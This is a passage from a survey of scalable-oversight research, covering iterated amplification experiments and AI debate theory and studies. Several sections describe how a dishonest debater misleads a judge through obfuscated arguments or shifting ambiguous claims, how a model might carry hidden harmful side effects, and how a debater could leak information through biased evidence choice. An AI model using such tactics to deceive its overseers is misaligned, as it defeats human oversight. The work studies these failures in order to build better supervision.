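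Some of the failures show how splitting a task can lose information. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Quotations calling the activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it.

Ought planned to test deeper arguments and longer texts, but the later posts on its website are about forecasting and Elicit, an AI research assistant. Its experiments therefore ended without a clear answer, after about two years of work on fairly easy material. The forum post *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* suggests that many people took the experiments as evidence against amplification, but argues that Ought had insisted on pieces of work that someone could finish quickly, which amplification does not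 require. Larger pieces would lose less context but be harder to check.

### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI tried splitting a realistic task with a language model in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarize novels averaging more than 100,000 words, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, until one summary remained. Labelers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level. The training otherwise followed the method OpenAI had used to summarize Reddit posts.

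A labeler judging a higher-level summary read the summaries below it instead of the book. Without this help, each piece of feedback would have cost more than 50 times as much. The model therefore helped people supervise its own training on a task that would otherwise take many hours to judge, as amplification requires. Because the model helped labelers evaluate summaries, Wu and colleagues also described the project as a form of recursive reward modeling.

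The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, ratings that some human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

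Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any single step, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next. Training on every level of the tree, which should have helped, worked no better than training on one early section of each book. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

As in Ought's experiments, dividing the task lost some information. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model received only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues thought a better way of dividing the book would solve some of these problems but not all. For example, a novel's main theme might be a slow buildup of resentment, but each sign of it could be too minor for any chapter summary to mention.

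The program split the books by length, so neither people nor the model had to decide how to divide the problem. This made the project possible but left out the part of amplification that Ought had found hardest.

### Tests with newer language models

If each small step has some chance of going wrong, a long chain of steps will almost certainly fail. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested a remedy on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a language model chose each move, and the software kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

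$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

At p = 0.99 and without voting, the first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average. A lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in 970,000, so a full run would still contain about one mistake. With a lead of four, the rate is one in 96 million, and about 99% of runs would contain no mistakes. Meyerson's team also discarded badly formatted answers, since these were often wrong in other ways. They completed the puzzle without an error and found that fairly small models were good enough.

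Voting works only if the right answer is already the most likely one. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of a right answer to about 16%. Ought's judges had this problem because, on average, they tended to believe most steps, including false ones. The puzzle also divides obviously into moves, and Meyerson and colleagues left open how to find a good division for other tasks.

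Not every task can be split into smaller parts. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary software handles the predictable parts of a task and a language model does the rest. Nine models, from a tiny one to one of the strongest available, scored the same on the tasks that could be split this way, but stronger models did better on the one task that could not. The best way to split a task also depends on the kind of task. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports that planning subtasks that can run in parallel worked best for writing and reading comprehension, but not for programming.

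Splitting up a task can also help people say what they want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), Zhou, Xi and colleagues divided the design of a website into a tree of small decisions, citing amplification and the book summaries as inspiration. For each decision, a user without expertise picks or ranks options, or answers "don't know". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting specifications met 55% of the user's hidden requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. Part of that gain reflects a weak baseline, since a standard coding tool that asked no questions reached 46%. A language model played the user in most of the tests, so the results are less informative about real people.

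Other researchers have tested whether a person and a model do better together than the model alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than both the assistant alone and people working unaided. This is harder once the model is better than the people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a fact-checking model that was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. When they gave people the cases where the model was least confident, along with the evidence it had found, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

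That gain was possible because people were still better than the model at those cases. The assistance also stopped helping as people got better with practice. In amplification, people and the model together have to beat the model alone in every round, including rounds where the model surpasses people at nearly everything.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky criticized the scheme in 2018, before the paper came out, and Christiano replied point by point. They disagreed most directly about whether small pieces of thinking can add up to great intelligence. Yudkowsky imagined a system of people who each work for only one day and are bright enough to learn algebra in that time. He did not see how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were mechanically following a program that none of them understood.

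Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that even people with little time each would eventually reach good enough answers. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether thinking can be divided, and wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks. The work by Ought and by Wu and colleagues somewhat favors Yudkowsky, because dividing tasks was slow and lost context even when one person could do them in a few minutes or hours. However, none of the participants had much practice, and nobody has tested whether a well-organized group could invent something this way.

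Yudkowsky also argued that a system built from trustworthy parts can still be untrustworthy, because if nobody in it understands the overall plan, their good intentions cannot influence that plan. Christiano replied that systems become misaligned because of particular optimization pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine them without introducing any. He conceded that aligned agents could still carry out a harmful optimization together.

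None of the experiments tested this objection, because they measured only whether answers were right or good. The misread passage from *Pride and Prejudice* is a harmless example of a similar problem, in which a judgment that was reasonable for one piece was wrong for the whole. Christiano offered a prize for objections to his approach. According to *Prize for probable problems*, the top award of $5,000 went to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, in small pieces.

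Yudkowsky thought an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person, and considered this the most interesting idea in the scheme. But he expected exact imitation to require an AI so powerful that it would already be dangerous. An inexact imitation might differ from the person in ways nobody could detect, and he worried that such errors would accumulate because amplification builds imitations of systems made of other imitations. He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also uses the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. Testing whether the program solves the cube would not reveal the signals.

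Christiano also thought perfect imitation was implausible. He hoped instead that a smarter overseer, built by amplification, could examine the model's reasoning and notice hidden side effects, and that other methods would prevent rare disasters. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

Meyerson and colleagues' result answers only part of this objection. Voting removes random mistakes, but a model with a consistent hidden flaw would make the same choice every time, and that choice would win the vote. The errors in the 2018 experiments were also ordinary mistakes, which the researchers could count because they knew the right answers.

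Yudkowsky and Christiano partly agreed about computational overhead. Yudkowsky understood one version of the scheme to need a million separate models to check one another. Christiano had other techniques in mind, but agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and thought that even a tenfold one would be "almost totally doomed". Training in the toy experiments took roughly twice the usual computation per question, but included none of these safeguards.

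Christiano later said that until mid-2017 he had thought something like amplification might work without many big changes. By early 2018, several months before the paper appeared, he believed that it needed more fundamental additions. One problem was translation by people who know only one of the two languages. A model can learn to translate from patterns in an enormous amount of text, but the evidence for a particular translation may be too large for the model to memorize and too complicated to work out again when someone asks, in which case no subquestion would recover it. He also came to think that amplification probably could not work with very large trees of subquestions.

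### What happened to the full loop

No published experiment appears to have run the full loop on a realistic task, with people splitting the questions and a language model learning over many rounds to give the combined answers directly. Wu and colleagues came closest in 2021, but they did not train a model to summarize a whole book in one step. Such a model would have had to read the entire book at once, and it would have saved little computation because most of the computation went into summarizing the individual passages.

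The idea of reducing hard questions to easier ones has survived better than the repeated training loop. Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes "amplified oversight", which aims to reduce questions too hard for people to supervise to ones they can. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues is part of this work, but it used a single round of assistance and did not train the model on the results. Researchers testing such methods mostly turned to debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the proposed methods, but all five earlier experiments it cites in this area are about debate.

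Some recent training methods repeat a similar cycle, but with an outside check on the answers. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns to write subquestions by being rewarded when they help another model reach a known answer. A reasoning model then learns from these subquestions and is rewarded for its own correct answers. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a small model attempts planning problems, the researchers discard the failures, and the next version trains on the successes. After five generations, the model solved more than twice as many problems as the original.

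Both methods are closer to AlphaZero than to amplification. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2018 that Go programs improve safely this way because the rules of the game define success precisely. Success is also precisely defined for a planning problem or a mathematics problem with a known answer, but not for a choice between two transit systems.

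## Debate as a game and its theory

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Amplification requires someone to think of useful subquestions. Debate gives that job to an opponent, which wins by finding mistakes in the other side's answer.

### The rules

The 2018 game has a human judge and two models, which Irving and colleagues called Alice and Bob:

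1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each gives an answer. The answers may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the debate and chooses a winner. The instructions might be to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing".

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Both debaters can be copies of one network that learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. After training, a user can take the model's answer without running a debate. To save people's time, a reward model trained on human verdicts can judge most of the training debates. If the question concerns something too long for the judge to read, the debaters can show the judge short pieces of it.

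The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that lies will usually lose to a good opponent, so the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Neither could then do better by changing its strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped training would lead to such honest equilibria, but said the claim had to be tested for each setting. They also described how training might go in circles. Both debaters could learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One could then go back to lying and win for a while.

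### One line of argument for a whole tree

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

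A full comparison would also cover beaches, prices, the weather in each month and every other destination. These points and the replies to them form a tree too large for a person to read, but the debate follows only one path through it. The judge can learn something about the rest of the tree from that path because each debater chose the best move it could find. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can learn from the final score which of them is better, without understanding the moves.

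For this to work, a debater that changes its argument has to lose. If Alice responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Refuting a single point must also be enough to win, even if the opponent has made several others. Both rules would be unreasonable in an ordinary discussion, and Irving and colleagues expected that judges might need explicit instructions to follow them.

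Debate can take far fewer steps than amplification to answer the same question. To find the best of 1,000 destinations by splitting the question into pairwise comparisons, amplification needs a tree about ten levels deep. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one.

### What debate could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues used the theory of computation to estimate which questions debate could settle. They replaced the human judge with a simple program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer questions in P. If one model proposes answers for H to check, H can answer questions in NP. If two models debate and H decides who won, H can answer questions in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,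 however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which the best possible debate, with a polynomial number of statements, gives the right answer. The proof uses an older result, that the answer to any such problem is "yes" exactly when a formula of this form is true:

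$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots)$$

In words, Alice can make a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on, and at the end H accepts. This means that Alice has a winning strategy in the game.

A long simulation shows how a weak judge can settle a question about a huge computation. Alice claims to know the state of a simulated system after 1,024 steps, but the judge has time to check only one step. In each round, Alice states the system's state halfway through the disputed stretch, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. Suppose Alice has followed the rules everywhere except at step 700.

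| Round | Alice gives the state after step | Is it right? | Bob disputes steps | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513 to 768 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641 to 768 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641 to 704 | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673 to 704 | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689 to 704 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697 to 704 | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697 to 700 | 4 |
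| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699 to 700 | 2 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 | 1 |

After ten rounds, the judge checks step 700 and sees that it breaks the rules. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have ended up disputing a correct step and lost. Doubling the length of the simulation adds only one round, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million steps, and 100 rounds are enough for more steps than any computer could carry out.

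That last case shows why Irving and colleagues called these results analogies. Bob can choose the right half only if he knows the true state at the midpoint, and the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody expects a trained network to solve every problem in PSPACE. The analogy suggests that a weak judge need not limit what strong models can learn to do.

The halving method also fails if the simulation involves chance. Alice could pick random events that are each plausible but together produce an extremely unlikely result, and checking any single step would not reveal this.

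The theorem also assumes that the judge is a program that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might accept whatever fits their existing beliefs. They imagined a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater claims that a particular lemma is the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute until the judge only has to decide whether three agreed statements imply a fourth. A judge who doesn't know what the terms mean might manage this, but might also miss a hidden flaw. Many real judgments also weigh several kinds of evidence together, and it is unclear whether debate would give the right result in those cases.

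### Debates about handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so the paper's one experiment used pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both players had the whole picture, but the judge, a small neural network, received only the pixels they revealed, four or six in total. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the winner was the player whose digit the judge then rated more likely.

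The researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and then left it unchanged. The players used a search rather than trained networks, choosing each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations of the game on the judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change its claim | Honest player wins, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
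| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures in the last column are strict because the researchers counted a picture as a win for the honest player only if that player beat all nine possible lies. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not show the judge a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

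The large difference between the last two columns supports the idea that committing to a claim makes lying harder. But random pixels are a weak comparison, because some of the improvement may have come from having players choose informative pixels. The experiment did not separate this from the effect of having an opponent.

It is also weak evidence about debates in language, because a sentence can be false, vague or true but misleading, while a revealed pixel is always genuine. The researchers also assigned the honest and dishonest roles, so the results show that honesty usually won, but not that a model trained on the game would discover this. They also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with one pixel each to reveal. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but had tried it only informally.

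*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turned the pixel game into a general mathematical model. In this model, the world consists of many separate facts, each debater can reveal N of them, and the judge updates correctly on whatever it learns. If the answer depends on at most N facts, debate always leads to the truth, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without the opponent's help.

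If the answer depends on even one more fact than a debater can reveal, the error can be large. Suppose the question is whether an even number of four switches are on, each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each debater can reveal three facts. The honest debater reveals the state of three switches, and the other reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge still thinks the chance of an even number is 50%, so the safest answer for both debaters is "50%", although both know the truth. Nobody lies in this model and the judge reasons perfectly, so the debate fails only because it is too short.

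### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The most serious objection came from researchers trying to make debate work. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described a problem they had encountered while testing debate with people on physics questions. They had already found remedies for several dishonest tactics. One such tactic was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They countered it with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

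They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that something is wrong but neither knows where. The simplest example uses a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but no known practical method can find its factors. A dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because (1) it has no factor below some value X and (2) it has no factor above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. If the debate moves on to one of the claims, the dishonest debater splits that range in the same way.

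In the simulation example, Bob won because he always knew which half to dispute. If he had to guess in each of the ten rounds, he would reach the faulty step in one debate in 1,024. In the others, the judge would check a correct step and choose Alice.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool anyone for long, since an honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics arguments were more worrying because they looked like honest ones. To build such an argument, a dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. It argues that the claim supports its answer, then defends that claim with another chosen the same way. After enough repetitions, some of the claims are almost certainly false, though the debater doesn't need to know which, and together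 they can support nearly anything.

Honest arguments can be long, so a judge can't simply distrust long ones. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters had written out around 30 claims and were less than halfway through. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is 63% if each step is 99% likely to be right, but only 1% if each is 99.99% likely to be right. The judge would have to tell these two cases apart by looking at a single step, which will nearly always be correct in both.

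Debate cannot rely on lies being easier to refute than to tell. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for the debaters to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. In terms of complexity theory, debaters with realistic computing power let the judge decide only problems in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. A physicist may have good reason, from long experience, to be 90% sure of an answer, yet be unable to give a layperson an argument that is sound at every step.

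The problem affects amplification too. A person might split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the split may look like a good one until somebody checks the entire tree.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes rules that make the debaters write everything down. Under these rules, an honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults people only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is.

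In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. Obfuscation no longer works because Bob can check every step. A debater who claims that a 617-digit number has no factors would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would take longer than the age of the universe.

Human judgment is rarely a clear yes or no, so another version of debate uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn that leaves out any with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would agree it has such a flaw. If Bob disputes this estimate, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

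This version works only if the conclusion is not too sensitive to small errors. If every probability is off by at most some small amount, the chance of reaching a given conclusion must change by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published proof require almost 20 million answers about the disputed step. Such proofs rarely aim for small constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

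The more important limitation is that the full argument has to exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed that the model could write out every step and that a person with enough time could check them all. That assumption fits long contracts and literature reviews, but not conclusions that a model can't explain in steps people understand, the cases that had worried Barnes and Christiano. The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately, and what happens when those judgments are wrong remained an open question.

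### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the short debates of the original proposal and gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the next round breaks up that subclaim. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's probability with human judgment. If Alice was right about the direction, she earns more the further off Bob was.

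Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine of them true, and neither debater knows which one is false. In the original game, Bob would have to guess. In this game, he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one and say that 90% is too low, but she earns very little because Bob was off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. To earn more, she would have to know something about the subclaims that Bob doesn't.

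The weakness is that Bob can also cast doubt on honest arguments in this way. The protocol therefore needs arguments that small doubts can't overturn. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, stability requires that

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. For a 100-step proof in which every step has to be right, ρ is 100.

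If a correct argument is unstable, Alice loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. An honest prover needs stability to win, but even without it, a suitable Bob still does well on average against a dishonest prover. The researchers suggested leaving mathematical claims to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

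An honest Alice also has to know whether each subclaim she might use is true. This is a strong requirement, since the physicist with good intuition might again fail to meet it.

With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, an opponent who guesses in the original game finds a single hidden flaw in one debate out of 100,000. With this protocol and ρ = 4, training would get a useful signal after roughly 1,000 debates. But the proof's bound on Bob's computation grows eightfold with each extra subclaim, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. The protocol reduces the number of debates most when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, but the number of subclaims has to stay small to keep Bob's computation practical.

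The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training would find him. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. The main theorem in the first version contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

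The 2025 protocol therefore only partly solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), it avoids them only where sufficiently stable decompositions exist. The newer paper proposes an "instance-optimal" protocol, meaning one that does about as well as possible on each particular problem.

### How much the judge has to read

Other work from 2026 asked how much of a debate the judge needs to see. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured this in bits, or single yes-or-no values. Alice writes out a whole computation as a list of elementary operations, and Bob gives the position of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the position, the operation's result and its two inputs. For a computation with s operations, this takes at most

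$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. That is 13 bits for 1,024 operations, 23 for about a million and 43 for about a trillion. They proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, are essentially those in PSPACE. Everything that debate can decide efficiently therefore needs very little reading.

This result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. A bit is also a poor measure of human effort. Checking one elementary operation takes a moment, while checking one step of a legal argument may take an expert an hour.

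In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) questioned whether a second debater is necessary. Debate assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one is truthful, which they thought might be unrealistic. Computer scientists have long known how a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful but untrusted machine. But those methods need an exact mathematical description of the task, and nobody can write one for human judgment. Irving and colleagues had added the second debater partly to get around this problem.

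Chen and colleagues showed that one model is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same even if a small share of the human judgments behind it are wrong. The judge can then check only a sample of those judgments. If up to 1% of them could be wrong without changing the result, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 checks, although it is secure only against models with limited computing power. Other researchers had already proved that no such method can work for every task that depends on human judgment. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Robustness resembles the stability that prover-estimator debate needs, and Barnes and Christiano named it in 2020 as one of the two reasons to trust a long argument.

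A debate may also do harm even when the verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) pointed out that a debater can usually win with many different true arguments, and can choose among them for reasons of its own. In their example, a model correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. They proved that small biases of this kind, each too slight to make the model lose the debate, can add up over many rounds to reveal a great deal. They also showed that letting the opponent challenge a consistent bias across several rounds makes this harder, but gives the judge more work.

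## Experiments on debate with human and AI judges

Debate works only if judges can tell good arguments from bad ones, and no theorem can show whether people do. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell of OpenAI argued that researchers would have to test this by experiment. Language models were still too weak to debate most interesting questions, so they proposed using people as debaters as well as judges. Such experiments require no knowledge of machine learning, and OpenAI began hiring social scientists to run them. Irving and Askell did not want to wait for better models because safety researchers often worked with video games and other simple tasks, while problems caused by human reasoning might appear only in realistic settings, such as a discussion of a question about values.

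### Judges who cannot see the source text

Several of the first experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters know the passage, but the judge has not read all of it. This imitates a situation in which a model knows more than its supervisor. The questions have known answers, so researchers can count how often the judge is right.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew the passage write one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who read both arguments did no better than judges who read neither. Later that year, the group added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* and again found no benefit.

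Michael, Mahdi and colleagues reported more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer. The expert had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models of different strengths as debaters. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters. In consultancy, where a single model argues unopposed, a stronger model made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right. This supports the central hope behind debate, that skill at persuasion does less harm when an equally skilled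 opponent argues back.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Parrish's group compared debate with giving the judge no arguments, while Michael's group compared it with an adviser who misled the judge half the time. Debate can help a judge more than such an adviser does and still not help more than giving the judge no arguments. The quality of the arguments matters too, since GPT-4 failed as a debater in 2023 where skilled people succeeded.

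### How much to trust a single adviser

Consultancy imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to argue well for whatever answer it gives. But the usual version is an easy baseline for debate to beat. Researchers make the consultant defend a wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always agrees with it is right only 50% of the time. Real models normally give their best answer, so researchers also use "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 75% of the time.

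In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Everyone could chat with the model, and half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

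Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 experiment by Bowman's group, in which people chatting with an unreliable assistant had outperformed both the assistant and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. The original success may have come largely from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferring to the assistant. That strategy stops helping once the assistant can correctly answer every question the person can.

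### Judges who see everything

Hiding the passage from the judge also lets debaters help simply by quoting it. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so part of the benefit in the QuALITY experiments probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. The supervisor of an advanced model might have all the evidence and still be unable to evaluate it.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones about mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. Debate usually beat consultancy, but by less than in earlier work. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

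In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a weak judge evaluate a stronger model. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was right. Neither the proposer nor the critic was assigned a position to defend. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the judge heard the same proposer defend the same solution without a critic.

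The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge cannot get a high score by approving everything.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in judge's score with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
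| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. In the other three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge could then work through that input. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at classifying solutions. Those judges also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead.

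Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and leaving out the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. This weakens the case for the long exchanges on which the proposal was built, although rebuttals might still matter during training.

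Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The first result also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Their forum post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes the condition as a capability threshold for judges. The threshold cannot simply be the ability to solve the task, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and still benefited. A reader of the post pointed out that every judge came from the same company as its debater. Such models might be unusually good at interpreting each other's arguments, or might miss the same errors.

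Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, questioned whether the models should compete. They used expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers and at least one was right. When each model had to defend its first answer throughout a debate, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking between the two answers at random. In their alternative, the models could change their answers and looked for the exact point on which they disagreed. The judge's accuracy rose to 62.1%.

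Letting a mistaken model concede makes sense when both models are trying to give the right answer, as the researchers assumed they generally were. But debate is supposed to remain useful even when one model is trying to mislead the judge. The experiment therefore shows that forcing honest models to disagree wastes their knowledge, but it does not test cooperation between dishonest models.

### Debate as a training method

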